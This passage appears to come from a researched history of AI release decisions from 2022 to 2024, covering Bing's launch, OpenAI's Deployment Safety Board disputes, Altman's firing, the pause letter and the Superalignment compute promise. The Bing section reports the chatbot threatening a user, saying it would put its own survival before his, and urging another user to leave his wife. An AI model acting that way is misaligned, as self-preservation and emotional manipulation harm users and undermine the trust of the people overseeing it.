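Anthropic later moved towards public commitments anyway. In the March 2023 essay it planned "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain level only if it could meet safety standards. This plan became its Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei hoped competitors would copy it, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, warned in 2024 that companies could easily abandon such voluntary promises for profit. Anthropic has since amended a core part of its pledge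 as competition grew, and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, accused it of dropping a "veneer of safety". *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic held back another model in April 2026, this time openly, by limiting access to Claude Mythos Preview.

The amended pledge shows how hard it is to keep a promise for years while rivals catch up. In 2022 Anthropic would have needed to keep one for only a few months, and it waited that long anyway without promising anything. A public promise would therefore have required little more of Anthropic and might have persuaded OpenAI to stick to its original date, though it would not have affected Google or Meta.

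## Microsoft's Bing and OpenAI's release reviews

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, owned a search engine, Bing, that had never taken many users from Google. In February 2023 it gave Bing a chatbot built on GPT-4, five weeks before OpenAI released the model under its own name. The chatbot soon threatened some of the people who tried it.

Microsoft and OpenAI already had a joint body, the Deployment Safety Board, to review powerful models before release. Between late 2022 and autumn 2023, three disputes arose over whether a release had the safety board's approval or needed it. OpenAI's directors knew about all three when they fired Altman in November 2023.

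### What Microsoft bought

On 23 January 2023 Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI without giving the amount. According to trial testimony reported by GeekWire, it was $10 billion, bringing Microsoft's total to $13 billion. That month Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the company's board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion, about seven times the money invested. According to a footnote, the return would increase by 20 percent a year from 2025, roughly doubling in four years. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed the figures in court but said the return could just as easily have been zero.

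Microsoft's licence let it build OpenAI's models into its own products and sell access to them through Azure, its cloud computing service. The licence did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had built it. But OpenAI did not regard GPT-4 as AGI, so this exception gave the board no say over Bing.

OpenAI's first deal with Microsoft had already weakened the Charter's promise to step aside for a project close to AGI. In 2019, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, put that promise at the top of a list of safety demands for the deal. He then found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. According to a New Yorker passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

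In an April 2022 email, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft for the software in its personal computers, and Microsoft ended up the stronger company. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so it took computing power away from its own AI teams and accepted "a massive dependency on OpenAI". These sacrifices gave Microsoft a strong reason to get products out of the deal quickly.

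### "The race starts today"

Nadella presented the new Bing at Microsoft's headquarters on 7 February 2023. He told the audience, "The race starts today," and promised that Microsoft would move fast. In an interview with The Verge that day, he called Google the 800-pound gorilla of search and said he wanted people to know "that we made them dance". According to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*, he testified in 2026 that Google had long been Microsoft's biggest competitor in AI.

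Microsoft gave people access to the chatbot gradually, through a waiting list. Fortune described Nadella as impatient for a wide release and quoted his view that a new technology can only be perfected "in the market with real human feedback". Nadella said this while announcing a race, but it was much the same argument that OpenAI made for iterative deployment.

Microsoft had tested the chatbot beforehand. In a statement for the British government's AI safety summit that October, Microsoft (2023) wrote that it had worked with OpenAI to red team the model and then red teamed Bing over numerous rounds. Some testers tried to break the chatbot, and others used it as ordinary customers would.

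Despite this testing, users found that in long conversations the chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it, and could become hostile. When Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its hidden instructions, asked what it thought of him, it called him a threat and told him it would probably put its own survival before his. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, it said it loved him, urged him to leave his wife, and described fantasies of hacking computers and spreading misinformation.

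Microsoft explained on 15 February that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or provoke responses in a tone the company had not intended. Two days later it limited users to five exchanges in a conversation and 50 a day. The following week it raised the limits to six and 60. In its October statement, Microsoft listed the limit on exchanges among the steps it had taken to manage Bing's risks, along with content filters and links to sources. It did not mention the conversations that had prompted the limit.

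Bing could do little harm beyond upsetting people, since it could not act on its threats. But limiting the length of conversations is a simple precaution, and Microsoft introduced it ten days after the launch. Microsoft could have started with short conversations and extended them as it learned more, though this would have made the product a little less impressive in the week when the company most wanted to embarrass Google.

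Microsoft gained little from moving first. At Google's antitrust trial in October 2023, Nadella denied that AI had dramatically changed Bing's market share. He said that even downloads of the Bing app were not "something you write home about", Fortune (2023) reported. He was a witness against Google, whose lawyers argued that chatbots had made search more competitive, so he had some reason to play down Bing's success. Still, he was right that Bing had not ended Google's dominance in search.

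### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft's October 2023 statement is the fullest official description of the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). Microsoft and OpenAI established its procedures in 2021, before any law or government agreement required such a review. A model that crossed an agreed capability threshold needed a review before its first release or before either company put it into a product. The companies' staff gave the board documents on the risks they had found and what they had done about them, including the results of adversarial tests and, in some cases, outside evaluations. By the time of the statement, the board had reviewed several frontier models this way, including GPT-4. After the board's review, Microsoft ran its own check on the finished product.

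The company did not name the board's members, publish the thresholds, or explain what would happen if someone released a model without approval. Both companies also stood to earn money from a release, so neither was an independent check on the other. According to accounts of the disputes, a release was supposed to have the board's approval, but the accounts don't explain who could enforce this.

The quality of the reviews is also uncertain. Helen Toner said in her deposition that making AI models was more like alchemy than chemistry, because there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety. She said the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto's (2026) report from the courtroom. Nathan Labenz, one of the outside testers of GPT-4, was blunter about the red teaming, the kind of evidence the board relied on. In Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman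 fired from OpenAI?*, he wrote that the project had only about 30 participants when he took part, that half of them were not really engaged, and that most had little skill at writing prompts. OpenAI's count of more than 50 testers covers the whole process.

### The test in India

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had reviewed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on the acceleration forecasts for GPT-4, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the company had used any OpenAI model in India. After the article came out, Microsoft confirmed that it had run a small test of the early version and that the DSB had approved it only afterwards. The basic facts are fairly secure, since Microsoft checked before admitting them and the admission was against its own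 interest.

According to the New Yorker, Altman briefed OpenAI's directors for many hours without mentioning the test. As Tasha McCauley left the meeting, an employee pulled her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that it "was kind of completely ignored".

Microsoft ran the test, so the missing review was primarily its failure. Altman was at fault for not telling the directors about the test, much as he had not told them about ChatGPT. A chief executive can't report every small experiment by a partner, but this was the first time members of the public had used the most powerful model OpenAI had built. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify on nonprofit governance, said it was "a big problem" if a chief executive withheld that kind of information, according to *Sam Altman had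 a bad day in court*, a Business Insider report copied by Sarkari Forms.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified that the model was not very dangerous, but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents while the stakes were low, so that people would reliably follow its safety procedures once models became more powerful. The test also provided an early warning in November 2022, when a user in India complained on a Microsoft support forum that a chatbot called Sydney was rude. If Microsoft had examined such complaints in a proper review, it might have limited the length of conversations before February.

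### Three enhancements to GPT-4

According to Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. GPT-4's main training ended in August 2022, so "winter 2022" must mean the end of the year, around the time of the India test and the release of ChatGPT.

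This is the least well documented of the three disputes. The evidence comes from Hagey's interviews with insiders, and Toner, the obvious source, later voted to fire Altman. Hagey's account is specific enough to check against the DSB's records, but neither company has published them. Altman might also have been careless rather than dishonest, for example if he expected the other two approvals to follow soon.

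The harm was to the directors' ability to oversee the company; the account does not show that OpenAI released anything without approval. The directors did not sit on the DSB and relied on Altman to tell them what it had decided. If his answer was wrong and only Toner's checking revealed it, they had reason to check his other answers too, which a part-time board cannot do for long.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

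In a video deposition shown to the jury on 6 May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel (techyes, 2026, carrying The Verge's report). Kwon's account did not match Altman's, so she had the model reviewed.

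Reports of her testimony refer only to "a new AI model", but other evidence identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 that could handle much longer texts. Ilya Sutskever described the matter in a memo to the directors, under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". In his October 2025 deposition, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, OpenAI's lawyer called this "the Turbo matter" and asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023, so Altman probably made the remark that autumn.

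Some reports confuse this with the India test. Business Insider reported McCauley as saying that Altman wrongly claimed GPT-4 Turbo needed no review "before its launch in India". But Microsoft's India test used an early version of the original GPT-4, about a year before OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo. Either McCauley or the reporter seems to have confused the two.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further than Murati. He contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one, The Mendocino Voice reported. Molo asked Schizer to assume this was true, and Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Sutskever did not know whether the review had happened, but Murati did because she had arranged it. Molo was therefore probably right that Altman had falsely said the model did not need a review,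 but wrong that it was released without one.

Sutskever's memo adds less support than it seems to. He got the screenshots for that section from Murati and never spoke to Kwon about it. He said in the deposition that he had believed what she told him but had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". The memo and the deposition therefore both rely on Murati's account and are not independent evidence. Her account is still good evidence because she was describing her own conversations under oath. She has founded a competing AI company, but as shown below, she had not wanted Altman to lose his job.

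Under cross-examination by Molo, Altman denied the broader accusation that he had fostered a "toxic culture of lying" and said he believed he was honest and trustworthy, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. He may have misunderstood something Kwon had said, but that misunderstanding would have let the company skip a review.

### Altman's removal

OpenAI's directors voted to fire Altman on 16 November 2023 and announced it the next day, saying only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They did not mention the DSB. Murati and other executives met the directors and threatened to quit unless the directors explained their decision or resigned within half an hour. The directors were still reluctant to give their reasons, so employees who might have sympathised with a complaint about safety reviews never heard it.

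The disputes did matter to the directors in private. Sutskever opened his 52-page memo by claiming that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", and he used GPT-4 Turbo as one of his examples. He testified that he wanted Altman dismissed, and that he sent the memo only to the independent directors because he feared Altman would otherwise "find a way to make [their discussions] disappear". Toner gave a similar reason for the vote in a 2024 podcast quoted by Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*. She said the directors could not do their work if they did not trust their main source of information about the company.

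Most of the other complaints had little to do with safety reviews. The directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned OpenAI's $175 million startup fund, though he said he did not benefit from it. Sutskever also accused him of telling executives conflicting things and setting them against each other. Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than a hundred people and found no single cause. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, however, Farrow included deceptions about a product's safety testing among the more serious allegations.

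The conflict also predated GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had been waiting until a majority of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left the board in 2023. The false claim about the legal department gave him a recent, concrete example of something he already believed.

Murati supplied much of the evidence but did not think it justified dismissing Altman. She testified that her criticism was "completely management related" and that she had wanted him to lead clearly and not undermine her work. Khaleej Times reported that she wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She feared that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Her view that the problem was management makes it hard to argue that Altman lost his job because he had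 endangered the public, since she was the person best placed to say whether he had skipped a safety review.

But a complaint about management can also be about safety. If the chief executive tells the head of technology that a review is unnecessary, and the review happens only because she asks a lawyer, the safety procedure depends on her diligence. Murati was describing the effect on her job, but the directors had to consider what would happen if the next person did not check.

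Sutskever testified that on the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had suggested it. He opposed the idea, but the other directors were more open to it. Anthropic raised practical obstacles that soon ended the talks.

Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit unless Altman came back. Campbell signed their letter, but she told the jury she did so because she expected her colleagues to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and thought Microsoft would care even less about safety. After Altman's return, Toner and McCauley left the board. Nadella objected to two candidates for the new board, including Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, because of their ties to competitors. He said Altman and others had asked for his opinion and that the board could have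 ignored it.

### Haste or weak rules

Competition was probably the main reason for the India test. Microsoft was preparing a product to challenge Google, and trying GPT-4 on real users was a quick way to improve it. Nadella spoke openly about competing with Google once he launched the product. Yet no witness said that Microsoft skipped the review to save time. A team at a very large company may not have known that a small test counted as a release, which would be a failure of the rules.

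Weak rules explain the other two disputes better than competition does. Competition did not require anyone to tell the directors that the DSB had approved three enhancements, and the directors could have read the decisions if the DSB had reported to them. OpenAI may have been in a hurry with GPT-4 Turbo, because it was going to announce the model at a conference and Google was about to launch Gemini. But Altman's claim was plausible only because the requirement was unclear. If the thresholds had clearly covered GPT-4 Turbo, he would have had no legal question to cite.

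The board's procedures were also new and OpenAI had been growing very quickly, so some confusion was to be expected. In each case someone noticed the problem: Microsoft sought approval late, Toner asked for proof, and Murati asked Kwon. But Toner and Murati were doing more than the procedure required, and Microsoft's approval came after people in India had already used the model.

OpenAI had time to fix this. For most of 2023, it could have spent a few more days on review without losing its capability lead, and clearer rules would barely have slowed it down. It announced a stronger arrangement only in December, after Altman's return. Under the new rules, a safety team would send monthly reports to an internal advisory group, which would pass recommendations to both Altman and the directors. The directors would no longer have to rely on Altman, or on an employee stopping one of them on the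 way out of a meeting, to learn what the reviewers had found. Altman and his executives could still decide to release a model, but The Edge Singapore reported that the directors had the right to reverse the decision.

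## OpenAI's products, training plans and safety research after GPT-4

From GPT-4's release in March 2023 until that November, OpenAI had the best model the public could use. It launched one product after another in those months, while Altman repeatedly said the company was not yet training GPT-5. In July, OpenAI promised a large amount of computing power for research on how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

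All of this work needed the same chips, called graphics processing units (GPUs). Developers use them to train large language models and to run the finished models each time someone asks a question. OpenAI did not have enough GPUs in 2023, so how it divided them is good evidence of its priorities.

### Ten launches in under eight months

| Date in 2023 | Launch |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other companies' software, for a small first group of users |
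| 12 May | Web browsing and plugins for paying subscribers |
| 18 May | ChatGPT app for iPhones |
| Early July | Code Interpreter for subscribers, which runs programs and analyses uploaded files |
| 20 July | Custom instructions, which ChatGPT applies to every new conversation |
| 25 July | ChatGPT app for Android phones |
| 28 August | ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for companies |
| 25 September | Image understanding and spoken conversation |
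| 19 October | Image generation inside ChatGPT, using DALL·E 3 |
| 6 November | GPT-4 Turbo, and custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users tailor to a purpose |

Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT upgrades coming next week* gives the May date for browsing. The dates for custom instructions, DALL·E 3 and custom GPTs come from ChatGPT News Today, a site that compiles OpenAI's announcements.

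OpenAI's only big launches for the general public in 2022 were the image generator DALL-E 2 and ChatGPT. The table has ten launches in 2023, four in the first half of the period and six in the second. The count is crude because it gives a phone app the same weight as a new model and leaves out minor changes, such as most of those in BGR's *6 Big ChatGPT Updates Were Just Released*. Without the Android app and custom instructions, the rise within 2023 disappears, but the pace is still far higher than in 2022.

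OpenAI announced plugins nine days after it released GPT-4. The first 12 outside plugins included ones from Expedia, Instacart and Slack, and OpenAI added its own web browser and code interpreter. OpenAI wrote in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) that users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT came out. Microsoft's Bing chatbot could already search the web, and ETCentric's *OpenAI Adds Browser, Plug-In and API Support for ChatGPT* (2023) noted that the new features put ChatGPT on a par with Bing. But Microsoft was OpenAI's partner, and OpenAI's explanation is believable because ChatGPT's lack of information after 2021 was an obvious gap.

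The browser also made GPT-4 somewhat riskier. When the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could survive on its own, a person had to click on links for it. OpenAI acknowledged that a ChatGPT with web access might send spam and fraudulent emails, or help people who would "defraud, mislead or abuse others", TechCrunch reported. The company added safeguards based on tests by people inside and outside OpenAI, and expanded access in stages. In early July, it switched browsing off to protect publishers' content. The Code Interpreter beta followed a few days later, Search Engine Journal reported. The limited release and quick correction largely matched the iterative deployment OpenAI had described, but the company kept launching products while it made the correction.

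Customers' complaints explain several of the later launches. In May, Altman met about 20 developers and startup founders in London. One of them, Raza Habib, published an account of the meeting and then took it down at OpenAI's request. Kahn (2023), in *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout*, summarised Altman's plans for the rest of the year from a saved copy:

- make GPT-4 faster and cheaper
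- let users give the models longer texts
- make it easier to fine-tune GPT-4 for a customer's needs
- let ChatGPT remember earlier conversations

GPT-4 Turbo, whose disputed safety review led to one of Sutskever's complaints about Altman, delivered the first two. Custom instructions provided a small part of the last. Altman also told the developers that he wanted ChatGPT to become a "super smart assistant for work", which is consistent with the Enterprise version. Nobody has linked the phone apps to a particular rival, and ChatGPT's large number of users was reason enough to build them.

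The image features are the only launch on the list with real evidence of a response to a specific competitor. In London, Altman put them off until 2024, but OpenAI began releasing them in September 2023, at least three months ahead of that plan. This makes The Information's report that OpenAI was hurrying to get ahead of Gemini more convincing. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI had found more chips. Parekh's *OpenAI “is heavily GPU limited at present.”* quotes a passage from Habib's account and a summary of the meeting, which both attribute the features' delay to the GPU shortage.

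### The pause letter and GPT-5

On 22 March 2023, the day before OpenAI announced plugins, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every major developer, and they called on governments to impose one if the developers did not act quickly. Laboratories would use the time to agree on safety rules that independent experts could audit. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

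OpenAI had written in its February essay that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. The signatories quoted this passage and replied that the point was "now."

Altman answered the letter at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 13 April. He agreed with parts of it and said that OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4's safety before releasing it, Business Insider reported. But he thought the signatories had missed "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". An earlier version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). He added that OpenAI was doing other things "on top of GPT-4" that had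 safety problems the letter ignored. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) suggested that he meant plugins.

Altman was more specific on 16 May, when Senator Josh Hawley asked at a hearing whether he would pause development for six months. He replied that OpenAI was not training "what will be GPT-5" and had no plans to do so in the next six months, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. He rejected a fixed pause because he was not sure what would happen when the six months ended. He preferred audits, red teaming and safety standards that a model would have to pass before training. He said OpenAI might at times find something it did not understand and need to stop, but it did not yet see "something that would stop us from training the next model".

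Altman told the senators that he saw no danger great enough to justify holding off GPT-5. He could easily have said that OpenAI was holding it off for safety's sake, and they would have liked to hear it.

Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter and was sitting beside Altman, told the senators he was less concerned about training GPT-5 than about companies giving systems to 100 million people without outside review. He wanted developers to hold back releases until they could make a good case that the systems were safe. OpenAI was doing roughly the opposite, since it was not training a larger model but was giving its existing one new abilities every few weeks.

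In June, Altman told an audience in India that OpenAI was "nowhere close" to training GPT-5. He said the company had a lot of work to do first and was still looking for the new ideas it thought the model needed. According to The Decoder, he also mentioned safety audits. This was the nearest he came to giving safety as a reason for the wait. Three weeks earlier, he had told the Senate that safety was not a reason for it.

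If Altman was telling the truth, OpenAI may have met the letter's main demand without trying to. The six months after the letter's publication ended on 22 September, and there is no good evidence that OpenAI trained anything meant to be more powerful than GPT-4 in that time. But the signatories had wanted developers to pause together and write common rules during the pause. OpenAI made no agreement with its rivals to pause, and Google said in May that it was already training Gemini.

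Outsiders also could not verify what Altman told the Senate. In February, the bank Morgan Stanley had used figures on Nvidia's chip sales to argue that GPT-5's training had already begun. Altman's denial is more credible than that estimate, since he knew the facts and would have taken a serious risk by misleading the Senate. But the denial was narrow, because OpenAI decides which of its models to call GPT-5 and could train other large models without contradicting him.

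### The failure of Arrakis

The Information reported in October 2023 that OpenAI had begun work on a model code-named Arrakis in late 2022, around the time ChatGPT became famous. OpenAI hoped to use it to run ChatGPT more cheaply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly canceled "Arrakis", its more efficient GPT-4 level AI model*, it was also supposed to be as capable as GPT-4.

The savings would have come from a "sparse" design. A sparse model uses only some parts of its neural network for each piece of text, so it needs less computing to answer a question than a conventional "dense" model of the same size, which uses the whole network. The design had worked in OpenAI's early tests, but soon after the company began training the full model in spring 2023, the team saw that it didn't perform well enough. Engineers spent a month trying to fix it before OpenAI's leaders cancelled the project.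 The team apparently never found out why the design had failed at a larger scale, and The Information's two sources didn't know. Researchers then turned to making GPT-4 itself respond faster.

Arrakis counts against the idea that OpenAI was deliberately taking a break from training, because the company was trying to impress Microsoft, its main investor, with its speed. According to The Information, a success would have shown Microsoft, as the two companies were completing their $10 billion deal, how quickly OpenAI could produce one large model after another. Meyer (2023) noted in *OpenAI’s winning streak falters with reported failure of ‘Arrakis’ project* that the failure disappointed some Microsoft executives who had hoped for such a demonstration. Arrakis does not show that Altman misled anyone about GPT-5, however, because it was not meant to surpass GPT-4.

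The failure also hurt OpenAI because it was so short of chips that it needed a model that used less computing power. In London, Altman told developers that most of their complaints about slow and unreliable service were due to a lack of GPUs. According to The Decoder's *Great news for Nvidia*, the shortage also limited the service for fine-tuning models, private models for customers with budgets over $100,000, and a version of GPT-4 that accepted texts four times as long. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI was "so short on GPUs" that "the less people use our products, the better". He was answering a question about whether ChatGPT would keep children hooked, so he had a reason to exaggerate, but he told developers much the same thing about the shortage.

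### Was the wait for a new model a choice?

By October 2023 OpenAI was at least thinking about GPT-5's qualities. Meyer reported that Murati said at a conference that the model might still make things up. On 28 May 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model", without naming the model or giving a start date for training. The announcement came 21 months after GPT-4 finished its main training and more than 14 months after its release. OpenAI had trained other models in between, including GPT-4o, which came out that month, but it described only the new one as a step to "the next level of capabilities".

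At least four things could explain the wait:

**A shortage of chips** may explain the wait for GPT-5. OpenAI could not serve its existing customers properly in spring 2023. Training a much larger model would have occupied many GPUs for months, and the company would have had to take some of them from people who were paying for ChatGPT. But Altman blamed the shortage for delays to features, and in the surviving reports he doesn't blame it for the wait for GPT-5.

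Altman himself gave a lack of ideas as the reason in June, and the failure of Arrakis makes this believable. He had earlier told an audience at MIT that "we're at the end of the era" of giant models and that OpenAI would improve them in other ways, according to AIwire (2023). A month after the MIT talk, in London, he said people had misunderstood him and that OpenAI would continue to build larger models, but they would be two or three times the size of GPT-4, not millions of times.

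The Decoder argued in April that OpenAI had little reason to hurry GPT-5 to market while it still had so much to build on GPT-4. On this account, OpenAI's lead would have slowed training, since a company that already has the best model can earn more from selling it than from replacing it. OpenAI knew from May that Google was training Gemini, and Altman was still saying in June that GPT-5 was nowhere close. This could mean that OpenAI felt safe in its lead, or that it could not go faster.

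Altman mentioned safety audits once in his remarks, in a list of things still to do. His Senate testimony is strong evidence that caution was not the main reason.

OpenAI probably waited more out of necessity than choice, at least until the autumn of 2023. It tried to train a large model and failed, lacked the chips for everything it wanted to do and, according to its chief executive, did not yet know how to build the next model. Within those limits, it chose to use its chips mostly for customers. It could instead have closed ChatGPT to new subscribers and put the capacity towards GPT-5 sooner, or used it for safety research.

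The months from November 2023 to May 2024 are harder to explain. The six months Altman had spoken of in the Senate ended on 16 November, the day the directors voted to fire him, which must have made planning harder over the next few weeks. But there is little public evidence of how many chips OpenAI had by then, or of when it settled on a design.

### A promise of 20 percent

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, promised chips to safety research and announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of OpenAI's alignment team. The new team would work on superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, which OpenAI thought could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years.

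The training OpenAI used for GPT-4 depends on people judging a model's answers, but people won't be able to judge the work of a system much smarter than they are. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as good at alignment as a human, then run it on a vast amount of computing power to work on aligning more capable systems. Before that, OpenAI would need ways to use AI to check other AI, and to search a model automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its inner workings. It would also need to test these methods on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave.

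This plan required a lot of computing power, and OpenAI promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date" on the problem over four years. According to the New Yorker investigation that Zvi quotes, Altman had talked about funding a prize for outside researchers, but in spring 2023 he began arguing for an in-house team. The magazine estimated that the promised computing power might be worth more than a billion dollars.

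Many readers understood the promise as a fifth of everything OpenAI had. The South China Morning Post, for instance, reported that the effort would take up a fifth of the company's computing power. OpenAI's wording was less generous in three ways:

- The 20 percent applied to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. As the company acquired more chips, the same amount of computing power would become a smaller share of the total.
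- OpenAI had four years to provide it and did not set a yearly minimum.
- The computing power was for "the problem of superintelligence alignment". OpenAI called the new team its main bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so their work might count too.

A source familiar with the team said that nobody had ever defined how to calculate the 20% figure, and gave three possible readings (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The table below shows what each would have required in the first year. For illustration, the last column assumes that OpenAI's total computing power had doubled since July 2023.

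| Reading of the promise | First year, as a share of July 2023 computing power | First year, as a share of a total twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year for four years | 20% | 10% |
| 5% a year, adding up to 20% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 1–2% a year at first, with most of it in the fourth year | 1–2% | 0.5–1% |

### What the team received

Four people who worked on or closely with the Superalignment team told the New Yorker that the team actually got 1 to 2 percent of the company's computing power. A researcher on the team said most of that was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, "with the worst chips". The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this, but the quoted passage doesn't include a company figure for how much computing power the team got.

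On the first reading of the promise, the team got a small fraction of what OpenAI owed it. On the second, the team got somewhat less than it was owed, and on the third, OpenAI had not yet broken the promise. A defender of the company could therefore argue that most of the 20 percent was still to come.

That defence has two problems. According to the New Yorker, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. She is unlikely to have said this if she thought OpenAI was on schedule. OpenAI also disbanded the team after ten months. Others at the company could have continued the work, but OpenAI has not shown that it gave any of them the remaining computing power.

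Kahn had reported much the same two years before the New Yorker did. Six people familiar with the team told him that the team never got anything close to the promised 20 percent. It received an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely turned down its requests for extra GPUs between those reviews. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions.

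These sources may overlap with the New Yorker's, so the two reports may not be independent. Researchers at AI companies also tend to think they deserve more chips. But Kahn's sources risked their jobs or their shares by talking to him, because OpenAI threatened in its agreements with departing staff to take back the shares of anyone who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about that clause and promised to remove it.

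Leike made the complaint under his own name. In July 2023 he had been pleased, writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). In May 2024 he resigned and wrote that safety culture at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. He later told the New Yorker that the 20 percent promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool". Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but he still had little to gain when he criticized OpenAI publicly.

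Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". Kahn understood their reply as a shift from theoretical work on controlling much more powerful models to testing the ones OpenAI was building at the time. Testing current models is a defensible approach to safety, but OpenAI had promised the chips for work on controlling the more powerful ones.

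In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system smarter than themselves. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

It matters when the shortage began, because OpenAI was well ahead of its rivals in July 2023 and much less so by the following spring. Five of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after the attempt to remove Altman in November, when Sutskever, the only member of the team with enough influence to argue for its budget, stopped working at the company. A sixth said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. If so, OpenAI was already failing to support the research when it had no close competitor, and losing Sutskever made the shortage worse. The evidence slightly favours this view, since nobody in Kahn's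 article describes a period when the team had the computing power it wanted.

Leike resigned a few days after Sutskever formally left, and OpenAI then moved the team's remaining 25 or so members to other work. Less than two weeks later, it announced that it was training its next frontier model and had formed a new safety committee that included Altman. Axios' *OpenAI adds new safety committee as it begins training next big model* (2024) connected the committee with the recent departures and with employees' complaints that the company had not provided the resources it promised. PBS also reported the team's end and the new training run together. OpenAI had said in its July 2023 announcement that it did not know how to control a superintelligent system, and it was now working towards more capable models without the team it had set up to find out how.

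### Which kind of pace slowed

OpenAI launched products much faster after GPT-4 than in 2022, which is clear from the public launch dates. The reasons are less certain, but demand explains most of the launches better than any particular rival does.

There is too little evidence to judge how long OpenAI waited to release models after training them in this period. The seven months between GPT-4's training and its release had ended by March. OpenAI did not publish the date when it finished training GPT-4 Turbo, its main new model of the year, so outsiders cannot tell how long it held that model back. OpenAI held back GPT-4's image features for six months after demonstrating them, then released them earlier than planned.

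If OpenAI slowed down anywhere, it was most likely in training new models. After it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, it went 21 months without announcing that it had started training a more capable model. Altman's statements, the reports on Arrakis and the May 2024 announcement are consistent with one another. But the previous gap was also long. Developers could use GPT-3 in June 2020, so OpenAI completed it at least 26 months before GPT-4. If the new model took more than five months to train, the gap after GPT-4 was longer than the one before it, though perhaps not by much. OpenAI had far more money by then, so one might have expected it to move faster, but it probably did not speed up.

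It is much harder to attribute this delay to OpenAI's lead. OpenAI may have felt less need to hurry because nobody had matched GPT-4, and no document or testimony rules that out. But the failed model and the shortage of chips would probably have delayed a company in second place too.

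## Release decisions once rivals had caught up

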